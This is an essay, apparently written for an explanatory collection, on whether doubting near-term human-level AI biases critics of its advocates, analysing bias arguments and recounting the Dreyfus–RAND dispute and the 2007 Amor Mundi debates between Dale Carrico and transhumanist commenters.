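# Does doubting near-term human-level AI bias critics of its advocates?

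## What is the dispute about?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Advocates are people who argue that it is likely soon and that people should plan for it, whether they hope for it or fear it. Critics are people who find fault with how advocates reason, speak or organise. Many critics also believe that human-level AI is impossible, or unlikely within the period advocates discuss. Some advocates think this belief, called feasibility doubt, makes critics unfit to judge them, and some critics think advocates' confidence makes advocates unfit judges too.

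Suppose a computer scientist gives human-level AI a 2% chance of arriving within 20 years. She reads the publications of a group that expects it within ten and writes that the group reasons badly. She says that it relies on a survey of people who were likely to agree with it, that its members mostly cite one another, and that it answers only the weaker objections. A member of the group replies that her review was predictable. He says that anyone who put the chance at 2% would find the group unreasonable, so her estimate explains her verdict and readers learn nothing about the group from it.

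Both people are fictional, but the exchange has real counterparts. In the comments under Amor Mundi's *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), an advocate suggested that the whole subject set off the blogger's "religiosity detectors". She writes about the group in her review and he writes about her in his reply, but neither discusses when AI will arrive, even though both have firm views on that.

### Three questions

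It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Is human-level AI near?
2. Is the discussion of it well reasoned?
3. Is this particular speaker biased?

The first question is about machines and the pace of technical change, but technical specialists cannot settle it alone. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the disagreement to three further questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up or stall. People with the same technical knowledge can disagree on all three.

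AI has advanced quickly since they wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, an article in the Hindustan Times, described it as the latest of hundreds of open problems that people had solved with AI since September. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Informed people still disagree about when AI will match people at everything. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an article in Understanding AI, gives two interpretations of the proof. One is that it is a sign that AI far beyond human ability is close, and the other is that the abilities behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

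The three questions need separate answers, because a forecast can turn out right even if the reasoning behind it was poor. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought itself, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Someone who believes that human-level AI is now close might credit Adams with a remarkable guess, but it would still be odd to say that coal had been good evidence. Good reasoning can also produce a wrong forecast. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of the more excited forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to level off at around 72%. An S-curve is a reasonable model for a share that cannot pass 100%, and Modis warned that later data could shift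 it, but use in the United States is now about 92%, 20 points above his forecast.

A biased person can also make a good argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that people who answer such a survey probably already take the subject seriously. In the more recent survey they discuss, 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller had noted the selection problem in their own write-up. The flaw is equally serious whoever points it out, so if the computer scientist at 2% raised this objection because she despised the group, she would still be right despite her bias.

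In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes the optimism of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s. Aaronson concedes that emotion and experience influence his own view as much as Kurzweil's. Even if that is true, one of them may still be much closer to the right date.

### What counts as bias

The third question needs a definition of "bias", because people use the word for almost anything they dislike in an opponent's thinking. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) treats it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a criminal court, which is biased if its wrong verdicts follow a pattern and merely makes errors if they don't. In the dispute about AI, the relevant norms are those of good judgement, which means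 weighing the evidence, reading people accurately and holding both sides to the same standard.

A pattern of mistakes may not be enough for bias, though. A reviewer of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and so keeps making the same wrong call against both teams equally. The calls depart from the rules systematically, yet most people would call this referee incompetent, not biased, seemingly because the mistakes favour neither side. Kelly himself says that many biases break a requirement to treat like cases alike, and that requirement is the more useful test here. A critic who is equally harsh about fusion power, string theory and AI may just be harsh, but the charge of bias has some support if she demands sources from advocates and not from fellow doubters.

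Bias also differs from several things that people confuse with it:

- **Error.** People once believed that the sun goes round the earth, and on the evidence they had, this was a sensible thing to believe. The same reviewer uses the case against Kelly, who seems to count such beliefs as biased because they miss the truth. The reviewer's view suits this dispute better. Otherwise whichever side turns out to be wrong about AI's arrival could count as biased merely for having been wrong.
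- **Disagreement.** Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, works out the range of probabilities that a reasonable sceptic could give and the range that a reasonable enthusiast could give. If two careful people can end up with different numbers, the distance between 2% and the group's figure does not show that anyone is biased.
- **Interest.** An interest is a stake in the answer, such as money or reputation. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who puts some warnings about AI down to company bosses who would profit from regulation. Andreessen has money in AI too. A stake is a good reason to check someone's work for bias, but people with a stake sometimes judge fairly, and people without one sometimes don't.

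Lack of ability is a separate matter again, as an advocate pointed out in the comments under Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007).

Kelly allows a neutral sense of "bias", in which a coin or a die can be biased without anybody being at fault. In that sense, a prior of 2% (the probability the critic gives to human-level AI before she opens the group's publications) biases what she expects to find there, and so does a prior of 60%. Bias of this kind is easily mistaken for a fault, but showing that she has it doesn't show that she did anything wrong. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, denies that the word has a separate neutral sense. Whoever is right, the group's complaint is that she has judged badly, and to support it the group has to name a norm that she broke.

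### The charge, step by step

Written out, the group's reply looks like this:

1. The critic doubts that human-level AI will arrive within the period advocates discuss.
2. Doubt of this kind distorts a person's assessment of people who assume that it will.
3. Distorted assessments deserve little or no weight.
4. So the critic's assessment deserves little or no weight.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 3 is normative, since it concerns how readers ought to treat an assessment.

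Premise 1 is true of the computer scientist, who has given her probability, but not of every critic. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, attacks the arguments of people who welcome the replacement of humanity by machines, but declines to call their proposal impossible. It concedes that both camps are speculating about feasibility. Other critics refuse to forecast, which is different from giving a low probability. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden among the "strong" sceptics, who think that long-range predictions about technology are either meaningless or not worth prioritising.

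Advocates can easily miss discourse critics, who criticize the way people discuss a subject. In *Criticisms of the Singularity*, Anissimov and Mijic introduce the objections to superhuman intelligence with two questions, whether it is feasible and whether it is desirable. Discourse criticism fits under neither, which may be part of the reason advocates tend to hear it as a disguised claim about feasibility.

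The argument depends mostly on premise 2. This premise is stronger than the ordinary psychological generalisation it resembles, because "distorts" means more than "lowers". People who think a conclusion is improbable usually think less of the arguments for it, and sometimes they are right to. To support premise 2, an advocate would have to show that doubters misjudge advocates, and do so in one direction. Forecasting scores can't show this by themselves, because they measure how well someone predicts AI, not how fairly she reads the people who write about it.

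There is also a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion. The conclusion would follow if doubt always distorted judgement, but the most anyone could plausibly claim is that it tends to. The group therefore still has to show that doubt distorted this review. The obvious way is to check what she wrote, for example whether she misquoted the group or skipped its best argument. But in doing so the group starts to answer her on the merits, and her 2% then matters much less.

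"Little or no weight" in premise 3 covers very different demands. Suppose a reader thinks it 30% likely that the group reasons badly, and would raise that to 70% after reading a critical review by a careful stranger with no known views on AI. If the critic's doubt about near-term human-level AI disqualifies her, the reader stays at 30%. If the reader should only discount her review, the estimate rises partway, perhaps to 45%. The mildest demand is that she disclose the doubt. The reader may then still go to 70%, but knows which parts of the review to check first.

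The stronger the demand, the stronger premise 2 must be. Disqualifying critics makes sense only if doubt damages their judgement so badly that nothing they say is useful, and the objection about the survey is a fairly clear example of something that would still be useful. Discounting what they say requires a real effect of roughly known size, while disclosure requires only that an effect is possible. An advocate who has shown that doubt has some influence on critics has therefore made a case for discounting them a little, but is still far from showing that they can be ignored.

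Disclosure here means disclosing the doubt rather than the bias. Kelly (2024), in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, argues that people cannot reliably detect their own biases by looking inward, and that this is necessarily so, not just a quirk of human psychology. If so, a critic's sincere assurance that she has been fair is weak evidence that she has. But she can accurately report her 2% estimate, and readers can use it.

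### The same charge in reverse

Critics can run the argument against advocates with hardly a word changed:

1. The advocate believes that human-level AI is likely soon.
2. Belief of this kind distorts a person's assessment of people who doubt it.
3. Distorted assessments deserve little or no weight.
4. So the advocate's assessment of the doubters deserves little or no weight.

In the opening example, the group member is an advocate assessing a doubter when he says that the computer scientist's 2% explains her review. If the reversed argument works, readers should discount his reply for the same reason he wants them to discount her review.

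In practice, critics usually go further and say that belief also distorts how advocates judge their own case. Several of Kurzweil's critics have accused him of arguing like a religious believer. Fisher and Severini conclude, more mildly, that the strongest form of the advocates' position rests on something closer to faith in technology than to science. This charge can be made at the same three strengths. A critic can say that advocates should get no hearing, that readers should give them less weight, or only that advocates should say plainly what they expect and when.

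Premise 3 is identical in the two arguments, so anyone who accepts it against one side must accept it against the other. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about two groups of people, and it could be true of only one group, or true of both to different degrees. Any real asymmetry between critics and advocates therefore has to come from premise 2.

Each side will probably find the charge against the other more convincing. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) cites a Gallup poll in which conservatives were more likely to see a liberal bias in the news and liberals a conservative one. Kelly observes that accusations of bias tend to provoke counter-accusations, and that people see those who share their views as less biased than those who don't. The Notre Dame reviewer of *Bias* asks whether both parties shouldn't become less confident if each has as much reason to accuse the other.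 Kelly answers that a person who is in fact unbiased will generally be in a better position to stand firm. That may well be true, but it doesn't much help the computer scientist or the man who answered her, since each will assume that they are the unbiased one.

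## How did the charge of bias against AI's critics arise?

In the 1960s, advocates and critics of AI were already calling each other unfit to judge it, after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A similar argument broke out in 2007 on the blog Amor Mundi, between a critic of futurist movements and several of their members. In both disputes, hardly anyone said outright that doubting AI distorts a critic's judgement, though the critics were much more willing to say that belief distorts an advocate's.

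### Dreyfus and the RAND meeting

Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy because slow progress had followed its quick early successes. He blamed the programs' method of searching through possibilities by following explicit rules. A person looking at a chessboard notices the part that matters without going through every move, and someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually understands it from the situation. Dreyfus doubted that adding more rules would enable programs to match these abilities.

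Dreyfus kept working on the argument for almost three decades. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), which a commenter quoted at length on Amor Mundi, he uses the example of recognising a chair. To recognise one, a person has to know how human bodies bend, that people get tired and what furniture is for, and each of these makes sense only against a background of other human activities. A programmer who tries to write all this down as facts also needs rules for deciding which facts are relevant, then rules for applying those rules, with no obvious place to stop. Dreyfus thought everyday behaviour could be orderly without following rules, in which case there was no complete set of rules to find. He said rule-based AI had reached a dead end, though he didn't claim to have proved it impossible.

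By Dreyfus's account, RAND held a meeting of computer scientists the year after his report came out, and the report was one of the topics. People there called it "sinister", "dishonest", "hilariously funny" and an "incredible misrepresentation of history". J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, tried to defend its conclusion that researchers should work on cooperation between people and machines. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) protested "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good" and said it was unprincipled to side with him even on that. Dreyfus was not neutral, and he picked the quotations himself from a transcript that RAND had cut before releasing it, so they may not show what most people in the room thought.

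Anyone can check an alleged misrepresentation of history against the historical record, but "sinister" and "dishonest" are judgements of Dreyfus himself. Papert went furthest, because he wanted Dreyfus to get no credit even where a respected colleague agreed with him, which amounts to disqualifying Dreyfus. But Papert's stated reason was that Dreyfus thoroughly misunderstood the problems. That is a complaint about competence, and Papert didn't say that doubt had distorted Dreyfus's judgement.

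Papert wrote a longer reply in 1968, a memo called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its tone was scornful, but some of it addressed claims Dreyfus had actually made. Papert ridiculed Dreyfus's suggestion, in a 1967 article, that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. This was a fair target, since the speed of a mechanical arm is an engineering question, and robots were playing ping-pong by the 1980s.

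Dreyfus's opponents answered his claim about chess with both evidence and ridicule. He had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The loss was relevant evidence about programs, because Dreyfus was an amateur. His opponents also enjoyed it as a joke at his expense, but the joke had no bearing on his argument about rules. Dreyfus answered that he had only been describing the programs of 1965.

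The best reply came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs. They pointed out that nobody had a specific rival explanation of how people or machines act intelligently, so symbol manipulation was the best explanation available. Dreyfus took this argument seriously. In *Mind Over Machine*, he and his brother Stuart suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new situations against them. He later admitted that this was unconvincing, since no one had found anything resembling a hologram in the brain.

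Dreyfus himself made the plainest accusation of bias in the episode. He wrote that the "philosophical prejudices and naivete" of Simon, Marvin Minsky and their co-workers distorted their evaluation of their own results. He called the response to his report a panic reaction and said that its causes were a matter for psychology or the sociology of knowledge. But he also said that his accusation took nothing away from the value of their research on particular techniques.

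Dreyfus turned out to be partly right. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Hand-written rules never gave computers common sense, and the systems that now write software and prove theorems got most of their abilities from training on enormous amounts of data. But Dreyfus also thought that everyday understanding depended on having a body, feelings and human interests, and programs with no body now handle most everyday questions competently. Ignoring him in 1965 because he was a doubter would have meant missing his best point, but his opponents' rudeness was no reason to trust him either, since he was wrong about ping-pong.

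### Carrico's objections and Tarleton's reply

Dale Carrico, who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, had a doctorate in rhetoric and taught critical thinking. In the autumn of 2007 he published a series of posts against what he called "superlative" technology talk. His targets included transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and Singularitarians, who expect AI to surpass human intelligence and think people should prepare for it now. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he argued that these movements deserved attention even though he considered them marginal, because their language influenced public debate more than their numbers suggested and because they expressed in undiluted form attitudes that more powerful people also held.

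Carrico called talk about technology superlative if it treated technology as a force acting on its own and gave it a sublime significance. Talk about big changes was not enough. In Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he matched three promised outcomes to three traditional attributes of God: superintelligence to omniscience, vastly extended powers and lifespans to omnipotence, and unlimited material abundance to perfect goodness.

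On 28 September he listed five objections to the way people discussed artificial general intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. Nick Tarleton, a Singularitarian, answered them one at a time in the comments.

| Carrico's objection | Tarleton's reply |
|---|---|
| Discussions of what engineers could "possibly" build are too general, carry too few caveats and concern distant, uncertain outcomes. | Feasibility doesn't settle everything, but how likely a technology is affects how worried people should be about it. |
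| They give these outcomes radical properties that stir up irrational hopes and fears, with little connection to present technology. | The irrationality belongs to the people who react that way, and some important subjects are bound to have this effect. |
| They play down or deny the social, cultural and psychological forces that shape technology. | Those forces matter less when a few people can build the technology. Advocates who ignore them completely are shortsighted. |
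| This makes their conclusions highly suspect. | The rule of thumb behind this is a good one, but it fails here. |
| They shut out or skew democratic debate. | Expecting imminent upheaval could discourage debate, but it is safer to discuss a technology a little before dismissing it. |

Tarleton's main complaint was that Carrico refused to answer technical questions that bear on how urgent the issue is. One was how likely it is that a small group with modest resources could build an AI powerful enough to give it a significant advantage over the rest of the world. Tarleton argued that if superintelligence had a non-trivial chance of arriving within a few decades, and would transform the world if it did, people should be putting much more work into it than the almost nothing they were doing. To Tarleton, Carrico seemed to have decided that it was not very urgent without looking into it.

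This reply is a good one to someone who tells advocates to spend their time on something else, as Carrico often did, because that advice depends on how likely the technology is. It is a weaker defense of the advocates' reasoning, because people can be right that a subject is urgent and still discuss it badly. Tarleton partly conceded this when he said that Carrico's criticism operated "at a different level, and rightly so".

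Tarleton suggested that the subject might have set off Carrico's "religiosity detectors". The remark was fairly gentle. He began it with "perhaps", said that Singularitarian ideas used to strike him the same way, and agreed that ideas that sound religious usually are nonsense. But he argued that a technology doesn't become unattainable because some people treat it religiously, and he accused Carrico of relying too heavily on a sensible rule of thumb. The triggers he named were the idea that superintelligence might soon transform the world, the movement's extreme focus on that idea, and the word "Singularitarian" itself. He didn't name Carrico's low opinion of AI's prospects as a cause.

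### Taking plausibility for granted

A commenter who signed as jimf, himself a former enthusiast, told Tarleton that he had missed the point. Quoting phrases of Tarleton's such as "nontrivial probability" and "highly likely", jimf said that Tarleton was writing as if someone had already shown the wider intellectual world that these technologies were plausible. Nobody had, he said, and Carrico was criticising people for taking this for granted. On the movement's mailing lists, jimf added, members dismissed experts' technical objections or shouted them down. He thought that anyone who couldn't see all this had fallen under a leader's influence or given in to hopes of immortality.

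He was right about some of the phrases. Tarleton did say that AI was probably "not too far off", and offered no evidence for it in that comment. But "nontrivial probability" came from a sentence that began with "if". Someone can ask what would follow from a nontrivial probability without assuming that there is one, and if asking counts as a symptom, an advocate cannot raise the question of urgency at all. The explanation jimf gave for Tarleton's blindness also reverses the argument from the opening section and puts it in its strongest form, because it leaves an advocate's disagreement with no value as evidence.

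His own doubts were fairly specific. When another commenter asked him for the most serious technical criticisms of AI, he recommended Dreyfus first and posted the passages about chairs, rules and the RAND meeting. He believed that no one would ever build an intelligence out of symbols and explicit procedures. Simulating a brain seemed less implausible to him, although it would need vast computing power. In a later thread he called it premature to assume that AI would run on digital computers, and thought this looked less likely as people learned more about the brain. Today's AI doesn't work by hand-written rules, so he was right to distrust that approach, but it does run on digital computers.

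Utilitarian, a graduate student commenting under that name, tried to find out how much doubt should reduce concern about AI. Utilitarian asked when it would have been useful to start discussing nuclear weapons in public. jimf answered that it was around 1939, but that weapon-scale fission was by then an established possibility, which AI still was not. Utilitarian replied that human brains prove that intelligence is possible, much as chain reactions proved that the bomb was, but granted that getting from brains to AI would take far more engineering. On this view, such uncertainty should reduce concern in proportion. If nine in ten new HIV drugs fail in trials, a new compound is worth at most a tenth as much as a certain success, but it is still worth something. Utilitarian also listed achievements in AI that might justify serious preparation, and asked the critics to name their own.

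Carrico agreed with jimf about the technical merits of these ideas. He said an outsider can judge a monastery's debate about angels on pinheads without joining the monastery. But he insisted that his main concern was how such talk affects present-day politics, and he saw demands for technical debate as a way of avoiding that subject. His criticism may still depend on whether the ideas are feasible.

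An unsigned comment, apparently by the physicist Richard Jones, supported Carrico. The writer had argued with proponents of nanotechnology on technical grounds for a few years. He was coming to think that Carrico's kind of cultural criticism might be more useful, because discussions that looked technical were often about deep ideological disagreements.

### Utilitarian's ten points

On 3 October, under another post on Amor Mundi, Utilitarian summarised Carrico's views in ten points and gave a verdict on each. The summary is the most careful thing an advocate wrote in the exchange, and it shows how much of the dispute was about something other than AI's arrival.

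Utilitarian agreed with Carrico that literal immortality and an end to scarcity are almost certainly impossible, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglect politics, and that dogmatic libertarianism was common in transhumanist circles and frustrating to deal with. Some of their disagreements were about values, such as how much weight to put on preventing human extinction compared with solving today's problems. They also disagreed about campaign tactics. Carrico thought that promising very long lives would damage serious research on ageing. Utilitarian thought, without much confidence, that it might help, since campaigners on cancer and HIV had changed research priorities.

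Utilitarian accepted the comparison with religion only in part. Some of the motives are similar, but people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, and only the antibiotics work. One could compare environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement with religion in the same way. So the comparison can't replace checking whether the claims are true.

In the fourth point, Utilitarian made the largest concession, accepting that many transhumanists give too little weight to mainstream scepticism as evidence about when AI and life extension will arrive. Two AI developers, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, had made extreme claims for years and been visibly wrong. Utilitarian added that everyone's forecasts tend to be too precise, so people should consider a very wide range of possible dates.

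The seventh point was about Carrico's own doubts. Utilitarian believed that Carrico thought superintelligent AI was less likely than Utilitarian did, whether within 25, 50 or 1,000 years. But Utilitarian had already lowered their estimates to allow for the field's history and the mixed opinions of computer scientists, and wouldn't lower them again for Carrico without new arguments. This was a reasonable response to a critic's doubt. It didn't require a theory about what was wrong with Carrico, and it avoided counting the same evidence twice if his scepticism rested on that history and expert opinion.

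In reply, Carrico refused to discuss feasibility or dates until advocates convinced him that they knew what "intelligent" meant, but he discussed feasibility a few lines later. Utilitarian had found it far more plausible that advanced AI would be built deliberately than that it would evolve from computer viruses on the internet. Carrico answered that both probabilities were so close to zero that comparing them was a waste of time. He didn't say what period he meant, but his estimate for deliberate construction was much too low, given how far AI developers have got since. He was more guarded later that month, in a post of 29 October on Amor Mundi, where he wrote that whether and when AI would succeed were still open questions and denied being certain that it wouldn't succeed.

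In the same thread, jimf suggested that the cleverest people had better things to do than examine Singularitarian ideas. Utilitarian defended the leading advocates, citing Ray Kurzweil's inventions and technical forecasts and Nick Bostrom's articles in respected journals, and concluded: "The charge against these people has to be bias rather than lack of ability." Utilitarian was telling critics which accusation was worth making against the advocates, Utilitarian's own side, and later described several criticisms of that kind as important. Carrico doubted that the leading advocates had exceptional ability, though he called Bostrom an original and often interesting thinker.

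Utilitarian also suggested paying for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, modelled on those that climate scientists had carried out. Such a survey would at least show whether outsiders were as sceptical as jimf said. Pollsters have since run several, which have the selection problems described earlier.

### Accusations of prejudice

Michael Anissimov, who wrote *Criticisms of the Singularity* with Mijic, objected to Carrico's method in another October thread on Amor Mundi. He argued that you can't judge a threat's probability from its rhetorical implications. He imagined Carrico at the first atomic bomb test, announcing just before the explosion that the bomb couldn't work because it would help the wrong politicians. He also said that everything Carrico wrote on the subject was *ad hominem*, attacking the speakers rather than their claims.

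Anissimov's principle is correct, and it rules out inferring a low probability from unpleasant politics. Carrico denied doing this. He was writing about how people framed the threat, and he pointed out that the science behind the bomb had been far more solid before the first test than the science behind superintelligent AI was in 2007. He in turn accused Anissimov of letting rhetoric influence his estimates far more than he realised. Carrico may have been right, but he gave no reason to think that Anissimov's estimates would have been different if the same evidence had been presented in duller language.

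Calling an argument *ad hominem* is also a weaker accusation than calling someone biased, because even a fair-minded person can attack the person instead of the claim. Anissimov made only the weaker accusation in this thread.

The exchange was abusive in places, and some commenters speculated at length about the personalities of people they disliked. Anne Corwin, who still found some use for the transhumanist label and took many of Carrico's criticisms seriously, objected to this. As a disability-rights advocate, she had seen opponents use psychological labels to discredit sincere people. She wrote that a critic who has accused someone of bad motives still has work to do. Her objection applies equally to accusations about a critic's motives.

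Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who had worked in information technology for 30 years, came closer to accusing Carrico himself. Commenting on *Superlative Church*, a post on Amor Mundi from 20 October 2007, he compared Carrico's hostility towards believers in powerful AI with hostility towards gay people. He acknowledged that the harm was not remotely comparable, but thought that in both cases people dismissed someone's political work because of an unrelated personal preference. Carrico replied that Prisco was mistaking disagreement for defamation. Prisco denied this, saying he was happy to discuss the ideas but objected to the insulting language.

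So Prisco was accusing Carrico of prejudice against transhumanists as a group. If Carrico had judged their politics by their label, that would be a real bias, but a different one from letting doubt about AI distort his reading of them. Corwin was unimpressed by the comparison, saying that most transhumanists were fairly privileged and should be wary of being too sensitive to criticism.

The thread also shows how hard it can be to defend oneself against a charge of bias. Carrico asked whether superlative ideas really had no effect on Prisco's view of present-day technology, and Prisco said that they had none. Carrico thought this impossible. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who blamed faith in future AI for word processors that "correct" writers who have made no mistake. Prisco answered that he hated such features and always switched them off, although he was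 confident that real AI would arrive relatively soon. On the face of it, this was slight evidence in his favour, since his confidence in AI hadn't made him like bad software any more. Carrico took the mention of confidence as a declaration of faith that proved his point, and it is hard to think of an answer he would have accepted. Prisco protested that it was only an opinion, based on his experience in the industry.

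### The most explicit statement

On 26 October, Prisco wrote in the comments on Amor Mundi that the critics might be scared of superlative talk because they were afraid of falling back into religious patterns of thought that they had found hard to shed. He added that people like him, who had never cared much about religion, felt free to consider interesting ideas for their own sake.

Prisco's suggestion is the most explicit attempt in the exchange to explain the criticism by something wrong with the critics. He offered it only as a "perhaps", and the cause he named was fear of religion. He didn't say that thinking AI unlikely made Carrico unable to judge people who thought it likely. Carrico replied that he had been a cheerful atheist for 24 years and hadn't found the change difficult, and jimf said that he sometimes wished he could believe. Their replies don't prove what motivated them,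 but Prisco had no evidence for his suggestion beyond the fact that they disagreed with him. Carrico then turned the argument round and said that nobody considers ideas purely for their own sake, free of unconscious motives and historical associations. If he is right, this applies to him as much as to Prisco.

In the same thread, Utilitarian worried about a different unfairness. Carrico used a term of abuse for members of the movement, and Utilitarian asked him not to extend it to everyone who thought that strong AI was possible, likely within the century and very important for humanity. A person can hold all three opinions without belonging to the movement. But the two agreed on how to read an opponent. Carrico taught his students that they understand the force of a view only when they see why other people accept it, and that it is a mistake to stop once they know they disagree.

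In the post of 29 October, Carrico wrote that advocates usually accused him either of lacking vision and imagination or of lacking scientific knowledge. He called these opposite claims, though someone could lack both. Both accusations are of incompetence rather than bias. Utilitarian, by contrast, wanted critics to accuse the advocates of bias instead of incompetence.

### Jones's explanation and the five charges

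Two days later, on Amor Mundi, Carrico quoted a new post by Richard Jones. Jones wrote that transhumanists didn't realise how few informed people outside their circles found the full version of molecular nanotechnology plausible. He could explain their attachment to it only as a combination of "group-think and wishful thinking".

This charge of bias against advocates came from a physicist who knew the technical arguments, but it was about nanotechnology. Jones was milder about artificial general intelligence. He said it would need conceptual breakthroughs whose nature and timing nobody could predict, which is a reason to distrust any confident date, including a very late one. His explanation for the attachment to nanotechnology also depends on there being no better one. Utilitarian's reasoning about AI, that a small chance of something enormous can deserve attention, is a possible alternative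 that people can follow without much wishful thinking. Jones also complained that transhumanists had too little imagination, because they had settled on one ageing vision of the future and couldn't conceive of the many other possible ones.

In November Carrico condensed his criticism into what he called "the five charges", in an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They differ from his September list, with less about engineering and more about politics. He charged superlative talk with:

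1. being so unrealistic and sensational that it disrupts public debate about technology just when people urgently need that debate;
2. heightening the irrational fears and fantasies about human power that discussions of technology tend to arouse anyway;
3. encouraging faith-like groups and identity politics that harm their members and weaken democracy;
4. promoting elitist, alarmist, escapist and reductionist attitudes that suit people already in power, whatever the speaker's own politics;
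5. showing in extreme form the irrationality and authoritarianism of mainstream talk about global development and technological progress.

The essay responded to Prisco, who had published a defence of superlativity. Prisco argued that nothing in the universe is supernatural, so minds and bodies are machines that people can in principle understand, copy and improve. He expected engineers to be able to transfer human minds to computers by the end of this century or during the next. Since he didn't expect to live that long, he had arranged for a company to freeze his body after death, reasoning that any finite probability was better than zero.

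Carrico complained that none of this answered any of the five charges, and for most of them he was right. Whether mind transfer is possible in principle has little to do with whether talking about it weakens democracy. Yet he spent much of the essay on Prisco's argument. He objected that things can be natural without being machines, that information always needs some physical form, and that scientific opinion gave little encouragement to people hoping to be revived after freezing. These objections concern what is technically possible, the subject he had accused advocates of dragging him back to since September.

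## Can talk about AI be judged without judging whether AI is feasible?

Carrico wanted to criticise how advocates talked without arguing about whether they were right, but he kept arguing about it. Setting a question aside in this way is usually called bracketing. Someone who brackets a belief studies how people argue for it and what effects it has, without taking a view on whether it is true. A critic of AI's advocates can do this for some complaints, such as that a group never defines its terms, but not for others, such as that the group is wasting its donors' money.

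### Two precedents for bracketing

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed that people who study science should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, a rule known as the symmetry principle. Historians had often said that scientists who were right had followed the evidence, and mentioned ambition, religion or politics only for those who were wrong. Bloor objected that both groups had ambitions, and that those who were wrong often had evidence too. A historian who follows him asks what scientists in both groups had observed, who had taught them and what they stood to gain.

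In the dispute about AI, the principle forbids a critic from attributing advocates' belief to their fear of death while attributing her own doubt to the evidence. Nor can advocates attribute their own belief to the evidence and critics' doubt to emotion.

The standard objection is that evidence sometimes explains why people believe something. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that people who weigh reasons may come to their beliefs by a different route from people who don't, and that a good explanation should show this. Suppose two people expect human-level AI by 2035. One has compared several years of test results, and the other heard it from a friend he admires. To explain this difference, a sociologist has to ask whether the test results support the forecast. Bloor's answer was that people learn from one another how to weigh evidence, so weighing evidence needs a social explanation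 too. That is true, but the two people still reached their beliefs in different ways. It is much easier for a sociologist to set aside whether AI will arrive by 2035 than to set aside how good the evidence for it is.

The other precedent is "methodological agnosticism", which Ninian Smart, a scholar of religion, recommended in the 1970s. A researcher can describe what pilgrims believe, what they do at a shrine and how much the town earns from them without deciding whether the saint heals anyone. Smart was disagreeing with the sociologist Peter Berger, who had recommended "methodological atheism", which means studying religion as a purely human product.

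A common objection to Smart is that agnosticism turns into atheism once the researcher explains beliefs as well as describing them. A researcher who says that a widow saw her husband's ghost because she was grieving has assumed that there was no ghost to see. Similarly, a critic who says that an engineer expects superintelligence because he is afraid of dying has assumed that nothing the engineer knows about AI would explain his expectation.

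Bloor and Smart designed their methods for understanding people, but critics of AI's advocates usually want to say that the advocates reason badly, so neither method gives them everything they want. Unlike most religious beliefs, forecasts of AI also have dates, and this one can be checked in 2035.

### Carrico's funhouse mirror

Carrico (2013) makes the fullest attempt to set aside the question of AI's feasibility, in the Existenz essay *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*. He contrasts "futurity" with "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, in which people with different interests struggle over what happens next. The Future is a single picture of how things will turn out, and Carrico calls it a "funhouse mirror" because it reflects the present with its desires and fears enlarged. On this view, a forecast of superintelligence is mainly a symptom of what worries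 or excites people now.

Reading a forecast this way means looking for the ordinary problem behind it. Carrico traces talk of superintelligence to worries about network security and badly designed software, and talk of living forever to worries about medical research and access to healthcare. He calls futurists' scenarios a poor kind of science fiction that has scenery but no plot or characters. He accepts some foresight, since every real discipline makes models and forms expectations from them. But he thinks a "trend" is a story people construct afterwards, and that literary scholars are probably best able to explain how such stories work.

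This can be illuminating, but a forecast that expresses a fear may still be right. A man whose father died of heart disease may dread it for that reason and also have it. Carrico seems to accept something like this. He says it is obviously best to analyse arguments on their merits, then asks whether Nick Bostrom's papers are not also ideology and promotion for the organisations Bostrom helped to found. They may well be, but a reader still has to find out whether the papers' arguments are any good.

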